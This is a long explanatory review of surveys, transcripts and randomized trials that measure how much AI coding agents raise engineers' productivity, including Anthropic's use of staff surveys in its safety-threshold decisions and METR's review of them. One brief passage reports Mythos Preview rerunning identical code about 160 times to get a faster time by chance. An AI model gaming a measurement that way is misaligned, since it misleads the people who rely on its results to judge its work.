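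Extra work in an AI lab isn't necessarily trivial, because much AI research consists of experiments that have not yet brought tangible value. Anthropic's pretraining team, which helps to train Claude, used Claude Code to build new features in 54.6 percent of its sessions, and much of this was running additional experiments. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches to a problem. An experiment that nobody would have run by hand could be worth more than a month of ordinary coding if it leads to a better model, or it could be worth nothing, so the table's discounts are more plausible for dashboards than for research.

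### What the session records add

To check the answers against behavior, Anthropic compared transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025.

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input, on average | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per transcript, on average | 6.2 | 4.1 |
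| Share of transcripts for building new features | 14.3 percent | 36.9 percent |
| Share of transcripts for designing or planning code | 1.0 percent | 9.9 percent |

An action is a "tool call", such as editing a file or running a command. Unlike the number of actions or messages, a task's difficulty has to be judged. On Anthropic's scale, 1 means basic edits and 5 means work that would take a human expert weeks or months. A typical task among those averaging 3.2 is fixing a problem with loading a software module. A typical one among those averaging 3.8 is building a caching system, which stores results so that a program needn't recompute them.

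Anthropic says that it studied the transcripts with a "privacy-preserving analysis tool", probably Clio or something similar. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model reads, labels and groups conversations so that no person has to read them. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94 percent accuracy. Recognizing a topic is much easier than judging how long a job would take an expert, and Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for its difficulty scores. Scores that were consistently too high would not distort the trend, but scores that rose with the number of actions, even when the problems were no harder, would distort it because the runs of actions were getting longer.

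The users had probably changed too. Claude Code was new in February, so the early transcripts likely came from a smaller, more enthusiastic group. Anthropic's follow-up, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude rated both difficulty and success. The message count in the first study had already fallen to 4.1 by August, so the follow-up must count interventions differently, and the two series can't be joined into one trend.

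The transcripts support several of the survey answers. Debugging, understanding code and building features were the most common tasks in both the survey and the transcripts, and the rise in task difficulty fits interviews in which people described trusting Claude with more over time. Runs of 21 actions are compatible with people fully delegating little of their work, because an engineer can let Claude take 21 steps and then check every line. Anthropic also classified 8.6 percent of Claude Code tasks as papercut fixes, which is evidence that staff did some of the extra work they described. It can't confirm the 27 percent figure for extra work, which also includes experiments and new tools.

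The transcripts can't confirm the main productivity figures. Work done without Claude leaves no transcript, so the records can't show whether Claude was involved in 59 percent of all work. None of the transcripts date from August 2024. Because Anthropic drew its samples in proportion to use, a larger share of feature-building doesn't show that staff built more features in total. The transcripts also can't show how long a person would have taken without Claude, or whether anyone would have done the work at all.

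METR had a model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work without AI. This replaces a person's guess with a model's. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats them as a soft upper bound on productivity gains, partly because the model's estimates were longer than human ones in most of the 34 cases that had both. When several staff members guessed their own time savings for a few days, every guess was lower than the figure from the transcripts.

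Logs are more helpful than surveys for detecting changes that people don't notice. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two years of logs from 800 developers and separately surveyed 62. Respondents reported higher productivity and little other change in how they worked. In the logs, AI users wrote much more code, but also deleted much more and switched between contexts more often. Anthropic's comparison did not include how much of Claude's code people later deleted.

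Respondents gave their names, so Anthropic could have compared each person's answers with that person's sessions, but it reports no such comparison. Using names may also have biased the answers, since people may praise a product more warmly when their employer makes it and can see who answered. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends anonymous surveys in future. JetBrains' survey was anonymous, so Agarwal and colleagues couldn't link it to their logs of agent use. Technical staff there reported a median saving of 10 hours a week, but in the logs, engineers made only about 10 percent more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Both findings can be true, because people used the agents for a lot of research, analysis and planning that never became a commit, but nobody can check whether the people who claimed the largest savings also produced more. Anthropic (2026)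 later surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage through a privacy-preserving system, so a company can make this link without reading individual sessions.

### What staff worried about

In interviews, some staff said they missed working with colleagues because Claude had become the first place they took questions. One person estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees said that collaboration on their team hadn't changed. Many were unsure what their jobs would be in a few years, and some expected AI to make them irrelevant.

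Other employees worried about losing their skills. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand learns how the system works, and misses some of that learning when Claude goes straight to the problem. But some said they were learning faster than before, and one thought the old skills would come back if needed. A few deliberately did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

Anthropic calls one version of this worry the "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to supervise Claude, and relying on Claude may erode those skills. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognized as a problem. The interviews can't show how common such cases were or whether anyone's skills had actually declined. If they do decline, engineers will approve more bad code, and the problem will not be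 visible in counts of approved or merged code.

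## Staff surveys used in Anthropic's safety reports

Anthropic surveyed its employees in August 2025 to study how they work. The company also surveys staff about productivity to help decide whether a new model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. These surveys are mostly much smaller, but more depends on them because Anthropic has used them as evidence that its models can't yet automate AI research.

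### Why Anthropic asks its staff

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. In late 2025, two of the thresholds concerned AI research. A model would cross "AI R&D-4" if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and "AI R&D-5" if it could dramatically speed up the improvement of AI models. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to meet a set security standard and make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. One worry is that AI could progress so fast that the company's ways of assessing risk stop working.

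Anthropic used to rely on automated tests. It gave each model tasks such as making machine-learning code run faster, many of which would take a skilled person several hours. A model that failed them could hardly do a junior researcher's job, so it had not reached the threshold. But Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, passed most of the tests. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model can do the job, which also involves weeks of loosely defined work with colleagues that the tests didn't cover. Anthropic thought that building a realistic set of such tasks might cost more and work less well than finding out how much the model helped its own staff.

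### Two surveys with the same median

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 who used Claude Code the most. They tested the model on their own research tasks for more than two hours, took notes, and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. The median estimate was a gain of 100 percent, or twice as much work done, and the mean was 220 percent, or 3.2 times as much. Two people described the model as nearly a complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats, but none of the 18 thought it had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

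Anthropic would count the survey as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of the respondents thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below 3x. The median was well below 3x, but the mean was not. The median is a sensible choice because a few very high estimates in a group of 18 can raise the mean without affecting the median. But the people who gave the highest estimates may be the ones whose work AI has changed the most.

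Most respondents said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than Claude Code. Anthropic concluded that the gain came from the model and the tool together, but mostly from the tool. This complicates a safety decision about a model, because the tool can keep improving after Anthropic makes the decision.

In February 2026 Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, this time deliberately including staff from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic acknowledged that the heaviest users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, and that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Estimates of the gain ranged from 30 to 700 percent (1.3 to 8 times the baseline), with a mean of 152 percent. If all 16 gave an estimate and only one said 700, the other 15 averaged about 115 percent.

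The median estimate in the Opus 4.6 survey was 100 percent, the same as in the Opus 4.5 survey. Anthropic called the estimates more modest than in earlier surveys, but only the mean was lower than in the Opus 4.5 survey. Opus 4.6 could still have been more useful than Opus 4.5, since ordinary users of a better model might gain as much as heavy users of a weaker one.

Anthropic's most important question for the threshold was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that guides a model through a task). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the five who said it was likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed to contradict this, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long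 tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement within three months.

Anthropic wrote that its decision rested primarily on this survey, but this time it had no fixed rule for interpreting the answers. It called the case that the model had not crossed the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model. As a precaution, it prepared the kind of risk report that crossing AI R&D-4 would have required, as it had promised to do for every model more capable than Opus 4.5.

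### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on the same survey to support the broader claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Anthropic let METR review this part of the report and see the unpublished survey questions. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the claim is right but the report's evidence is inadequate to establish it.

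One serious problem was the choice of answers. The lowest option for the replacement question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have produced the same result whether everyone privately put the chance at 40 percent or at one in a thousand. A 40 percent chance of crossing a safety threshold within three months is not very low, and it is a reason to start preparing.

METR also thought the wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do. The survey's title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening told staff that their answers would help to rule ASL-4, a stricter level of Anthropic's safety standards, in or out. The replacement question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it didn't prompt anyone who had been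 too dismissive of the model to reconsider. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR also raised the more common worry that staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, citing its own 2025 trial as a reason to doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work. This bias and the tendency to give the expected answer don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different questions. An engineer might overestimate the time Claude saves and still give the expected answer about whether it could replace a junior colleague. METR especially doubted that staff who hadn't used a model much could judge what it might do with better scaffolding.

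Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument, because AI could speed up research dramatically before fully automating it. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs all the experiments and analyzes the results while people choose the overall direction. AI progress could then be far faster even though research would not be fully automated. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that AI research is likely to be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology or cybersecurity, because Anthropic was using the automation of AI research as an early warning for those fields.

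METR found a counting mistake as well. The risk report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one person didn't answer. The report also left out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the scaffolding improvements staff were asked to imagine. The omission made the result sound stronger, because a model that can't replace a researcher after modest improvements might do so after large ones. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and wrote an updated version of its review on that assumption.

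METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of evidence from outside the risk report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating one of them. Based on the risk report alone, METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic relied on the survey when deciding whether to release the model, before there was any evidence from public use.

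METR recommended that Anthropic use larger samples and more neutral wording, and either offer a lowest option such as "<1% chance" or let people enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe how long respondents had used the model, and to track less subjective signs of progress, such as how efficiently its algorithms use compute.

### The fourfold figure

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its policy had a new threshold. A model would cross it by substituting for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic surveyed 18 staff. One thought Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of becoming one after three months' work on scaffolding. Anthropic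 suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't do so this time.

Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people thought Opus 4.6 was a replacement or would probably become one, and 5 of 18 thought roughly the same about Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Samples this small can easily fail to show a real difference, and staff may expect more of a "replacement" as models improve. The question seems too imprecise to track progress from one model to the next.

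Anthropic published more detailed survey answers about Mythos Preview with its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads them as showing that most staff didn't expect Mythos Preview to fully replace an entry-level researcher, but thought it had almost an even chance of handling ambiguous week-long tasks and would probably manage well-defined ones. Asking about tasks of different difficulty reveals more than a single question about a whole job would.

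Anthropic had also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. A geometric mean, found by multiplying n answers together and taking the nth root, is less affected by a few very large answers than an ordinary mean. For example, the geometric mean of 2, 2 and 16 is 4, while the ordinary mean is 6.7.

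A median of 4 would have failed the rule that Anthropic applied to Opus 4.5, which required a median below 3. Failing would mean only that the survey couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had warned that the rule was likely to change, but it set no new cut-off for Mythos Preview. Because progress also depends on compute, Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

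Anthropic's decision now rested mainly on its experience using the model. It judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and gave examples of failures. In one, after speeding up some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a faster time by chance. Anthropic admitted that outsiders would find it hard to check such a judgment, and it was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model.

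Some of Anthropic's staff were also too enthusiastic in the first weeks of internal use, claiming that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution appeared to be real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed. Still, the same enthusiasm might well have led staff to give higher answers to the productivity question.

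### What staff meant by 4 times

The system card for Mythos Preview gave the fourfold figure without the exact question or the number of people who answered. Greenblatt complained in Redwood Research's April post that readers couldn't tell what "productivity uplift" meant, how long people had spent on their answers, or whether the company believed the figure. Anthropic had written that it took the result "seriously", but had not said the figure was right. Outsiders couldn't try the model because it wasn't public. Greenblatt thought the survey was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up research.

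Greenblatt thought the most natural reading was a serial labor acceleration of 4. He considered an acceleration that large very unlikely, and wrote that he would expect full automation of AI research much sooner if he believed it. His own low-confidence guess was about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering alone. He also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

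The system card also claimed that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If the 4 was a serial labor acceleration, doubling the pace would take a factor of about 40, but Greenblatt estimated that about 5 would be enough. He could make sense of the claim only if the survey mostly recorded people's impressions, so that an answer of 40 might correspond to a much smaller real acceleration. If Anthropic meant that, he wanted the company to say so clearly.

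In a comment on the post, a Redwood Research reader compared the 4 with the mean of 2.52 times for Opus 4.6 and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59 percent better for productivity. But the 4 is a geometric mean and the 2.52 is an ordinary mean, which is usually higher when answers vary as much as these did. The median doubled from 2 to 4, but the respondents were different and the question may have been too.

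Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the question and to give the views of the company and key individuals, such as co-founder Jared Kaplan, using a precise definition of uplift. He thought that, ideally, a third party would run the surveys the same way at every AI company.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, reported a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing around 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic expected that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower", because many respondents might not have thought carefully about possible biases or the details of the question, and because METR had shown that developers can overestimate AI's effect. It still found the overall claim plausible, but didn't estimate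 how much lower the true figure was.

The phrase about projects seems designed to exclude work that people do only because AI has made it quick. But it doesn't exclude all such work, since a researcher might have worked on the same project anyway and still have added dashboards and analyses that they would never have built by hand. "Output" could also mean more text and code, more progress on the project, or the same work in less time. Greenblatt's complaint therefore still partly applies.

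In the simplest version of Kwa's model, the eightfold rise in code output alone gives an acceleration of only 2.8. For the acceleration to reach the survey's fourfold figure, AI would also have to double researchers' output of everything else, including thinking, discussion and writing. Kwa takes the survey as a sign that AI helps with more than code, but discounts it because people were judging their own work.

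### METR's survey of speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately to avoid some of these ambiguities. It defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Participants included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for 7 months.

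METR asked what fraction of the value would have been there without AI, besides asking how long equally valuable work would have taken and how many copies of the respondent the team would need. The time and fraction answers should match, since someone who would need two months without AI to do a month's work would produce half as much in one month. But the two sets of answers differed noticeably. Across all three questions, the wording alone could change the median by about 40 percent.

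METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value than it found. In its example, an academic spends 10 percent of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI speeds up nothing else, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI, but the website may add very little value.

To check whether the answers were believable, METR removed 10 people whose answers had many inconsistencies, then examined the seven who had claimed gains in value of 10 times or more on at least two questions. In the two cases where METR could see the work, it was confident that the people had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group it examined. METR suspects this is because they know about its earlier findings on overestimation and have adjusted for them, though they may also have adjusted too much or do work that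 benefits less from AI.

The surveys compare as follows, with percentage gains converted into multiples.

| Survey | Respondents | Median | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users | 2 times as productive | Mean 3.2 times; none thought it crossed the threshold |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of roles | 2 times as productive | Range 1.3 to 8 times; 5 expected a replacement before the follow-up |
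| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (replacement question) | 18 | – | 1 said already a replacement; 4 said a 50 percent chance |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (March 2026 poll) | 130, from research teams | About 4 times the output | Geometric mean about 4 times |
| METR (February to April 2026) | 349, from many employers | 3 times the speed; 1.4 to 2 times the value | Forecast of 2.5 times the value by March 2027 |

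If Anthropic's 130 respondents were thinking mainly of speed, and if their gains in value were as far below their gains in speed as in METR's survey, then 4 times the output corresponds to about 1.9 to 2.7 times the value. That range is close to Kwa's estimates from code output and above Greenblatt's guess of 1.55. The conversion is rough and assumes that people judge speed accurately.

Anthropic's staff may also really gain more than METR's respondents. They had Mythos Preview, which wasn't on sale, and METR found that people who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains. But most of METR's respondents have no stake in the company that makes the tool. METR's survey has its own selection problem, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI.

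METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who might be less biased about the gains than the people doing the work. Greenblatt would prefer to ask employees who follow AI forecasting and understand exactly what the different kinds of uplift mean, even if they aren't a representative sample. Anthropic asked technical staff to judge their own productivity, and mostly chose them by team or by how much they used Claude. METR would like to run a similar survey inside the major AI companies, which would at least let people compare the companies' answers to the same question.

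## Experiments that compare felt and measured speedups

The main weakness of a staff survey is that someone who finishes a task with AI in an hour has to guess how long it would have taken by hand. Better wording can't fix this. Records of past work don't fix it either, because people choose which tasks to give to AI. An engineer who gives Claude the simple one-hour jobs and keeps the difficult three-hour jobs will seem to work three times faster with AI, even if it saves no time.

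In a randomized controlled trial, each engineer lists some tasks, and a coin flip decides, instead of the engineer, which ones may be done with AI. With enough tasks, the AI and non-AI groups contain about the same mix of easy and hard work, so a clear difference in average time comes from AI. This measures the coding speedup on tasks that engineers picked before they knew whether they could use AI.

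### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers worked on their own projects, which they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

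Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, with a target of two hours or less per task, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. After the coin flips, the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

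| Whose estimate | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | 39 percent less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | 38 percent less |
| The developers, before starting | 24 percent less |
| The developers, after finishing | 20 percent less |
| Measured | 19 percent more |

The developers believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. They could judge time reasonably well in general, since they forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI would change those times.

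The measured slowdown is less certain than the gap between belief and measurement. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, which barely excludes zero, and another method of calculating it gives a somewhat wider range. The evidence that AI didn't make these developers faster is stronger than the evidence that it made them a fifth slower. But even at the favorable end of the interval, developers who believed AI had saved them a lot of time had lost a little.

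### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear about the other ten. They warn against relying on any single explanation, because the trial was too small to test them separately.

Most of the five factors behind the slowdown concern how well the developers knew their projects. AI slowed them more on kinds of tasks they had done many times before. The codebases were large and old, and much of what a contributor needs to know was undocumented, such as which odd-looking lines must stay to support users with old data. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and when they could use AI they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Their optimism also contributed to the slowdown, because using AI was optional and a developer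 who had noticed the slowdown could have stopped.

Cheating doesn't explain the slowdown, because the researchers found AI use in only three of 54 recordings of tasks that were supposed to exclude it. Errors in the reported hours don't explain it either. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25 percent based on the length of the video and 24 percent based on the developers' own reports.

Lack of practice is harder to rule out, because only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. Their results didn't clearly improve over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours was faster with AI, which at first suggested that long experience helps. After publication, another developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and actually had more than 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him brings the average speedup for experienced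 users to about zero.

Developers also wrote more code when they could use AI. Relative to the time they had forecast for each task, they wrote 47 percent more lines. The difference is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in six. Kwa's estimate from the same trial is higher, at 1.83 times as many lines per task, so the trial gives only a rough idea of how much longer AI-assisted code is. The extra lines could be padding or real additions that developers wouldn't have bothered to make by hand. Real additions would partly explain why the AI tasks took longer, but developers who thought their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

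Developers may have felt faster with AI because the work felt easier and so seemed to take less time. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing, or doing nothing visible on screen. Some said the work took less effort, although others noticed no difference, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial.

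Becker and colleagues wrote that more reliable models could speed up the same people on the same projects. Their result applies to tools from the first half of 2025, in a setting that favored the humans.

### The follow-up that developers wouldn't finish

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The estimate for the new developers was 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero change.

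METR doesn't trust these numbers because many of the developers it wanted to study would no longer let a coin flip decide whether they could use AI on a task. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

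Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10 percent on each. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight to the trial, the measured saving would be 10 percent. Across all ten, AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67 percent.

METR thinks the problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But that minority probably includes the heaviest AI users, who are most like staff at an AI lab. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive.

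Other problems arose during the work. One developer completed none of the tasks the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. If developers drop the slowest of those tasks, the remaining ones make working by hand look faster than it is. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, then found it hard to say how long either had taken. Some produced different amounts of tests and documentation with AI than without it, which could push the estimate in either direction.

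METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, but calls the data very weak evidence of its size. METR is more confident in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, which attributes "material acceleration" to newer models. That confidence comes partly from conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that had been very misleading a year earlier. People's refusal to give up AI is more persuasive because it cost them money. Still, most developers in the 2025 trial kept using a tool that had not made them faster, so liking a tool is weak evidence of speed.

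*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the same data, gives some support to METR's view of the bias. It estimated a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten most. If developers can tell to some extent where AI will help, the tasks they held back were probably ones where it would have helped more than average. The largest speedup for any single developer was 25 percent, far below what some participants claimed, though this figure also excludes any tasks that developer held back.

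METR has considered several ways to redesign the trial, each with a drawback. Short, intensive experiments at higher pay might persuade more people to accept random assignment. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from holding any back, but the tasks would no longer be their real work. METR could also assign people, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. This would stop participants from picking tasks, but it would make recruitment harder and the results less precise.

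These designs all become more expensive as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without costs $100 in the AI group and $1,000 in the other. METR has also suggested asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them so that they all have a reason to answer carefully.

### Google's trial

Google avoided the problem of withheld tasks by giving every participant the same task. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) recruited 96 of the company's engineers and randomly chose half of them to use AI. The engineers had to turn ten existing files into a service that records messages from an imaginary product. The AI group had code completion, a feature that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and one that edits code from typed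 instructions. The other group turned all three off.

In an experiment by Paradis and colleagues, engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114, a difference of 16 percent. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and experience with AI tools, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by 21 percent. The interval for that estimate runs from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more, so it just includes no effect. They acknowledge that they were evaluating their own team's tools and warn that the result may not apply to other tools or later years.

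The engineers in Google's trial had never seen the code before, while METR's developers had worked on theirs for years. That difference could account for much of the gap between the 21 percent time saving in Google's trial and the 19 percent slowdown in METR's. Paradis and colleagues also cite a trial in which developers, mostly freelancers, wrote a basic web server 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, a task that required no knowledge of an existing codebase. In trials with these early tools, AI helped less the more the task resembled maintaining a mature product.

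Experiments that count finished work give more favorable results. Paradis and colleagues describe three field experiments with 4,867 developers in their ordinary jobs, in which those with access to Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests. But a developer can split one change into two pull requests, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more work done.

### Company studies from 2026

Larger studies of newer agents exist, but they did not use random assignment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI to its engineers. They used colleagues who never tried either agent to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the agents. Between January 5 and April 29, 2026, the adopters merged 24 percent more than predicted (interval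 14.5 to 33.7 percent). The gain didn't clearly fade over those four months.

As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found a difference of about minus 1 percent, so the two groups had evidently been following similar trends before the real rollout. But engineers chose when to start using agents, which can bias the estimate, as with Google's Transform Code. The same problem affects a second result. Engineers merged 50 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they used none, and 15 percent more in weeks with three days of use. The researchers describe this result as an association only.

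Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24 percent is what agents added to older AI tools. The gain over having no AI could be larger. Microsoft sells the tools, employs all three researchers and owns GitHub. The researchers found a larger gain from Copilot CLI than from Claude Code (25 percent against 11 percent in weeks when engineers used each), but the engineers were not randomly assigned to a tool.

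*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed software company whose conditions are closer to those at an AI lab. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on their AI spending. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026, output per person had nearly doubled. With strict controls for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, the gain at the observed levels of use was about 1.5 times.

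By then the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored, and its output had roughly doubled. Merged pull requests were the official target, so developers had a reason to inflate their number. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the added pull requests were larger than before, with a higher proportion of features and bug fixes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

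Reviewers took on much of the extra work. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than people did. Developers undid changes and made later fixes at about the same rates as before, which suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but some problems take longer than a few months to appear.

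| Study | People and period | Method | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, summer 2024 | Random by person, one set task | 21 percent less time (40 percent less to 3 percent more) |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Random by task, own work | 19 percent more time (2 to 39 percent more) |
| METR, returning developers | 10, from August 2025 | Random by task, own work | 18 percent less time (38 percent less to 9 percent more) |
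| METR, new developers | 47, from August 2025 | Random by task, own work | 4 percent less time (15 percent less to 9 percent more) |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company, 2024 to 2026 | Before and after each person's adoption | 12 percent more pull requests at first, about 1.5 to 2 times as many later |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers, early 2026 | Adopters against a prediction from non-adopters | 24 percent more merged pull requests (14.5 to 33.7 percent) |

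### Estimating the missing half from transcripts

If people won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. METR did this with its staff's January 2026 transcripts and estimated speedups of 1.5 to 13 times. A model estimated the time without AI, counting only the work that succeeded and leaving out failed attempts and time spent setting up agents. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message.

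The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's estimates for the same transcripts. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but not a 1.5-fold saving from a 2.5-fold one. The people's estimates are also guesses. METR has proposed comparing the method with a randomized trial, which would be a much stronger test.

The ratio applies only to the hours that people spent with Claude Code. If a researcher codes with it for four hours, working four times as fast, and spends another four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day. That is an overall speedup of 2.5 times, and Cadillac tasks inflate even this figure.

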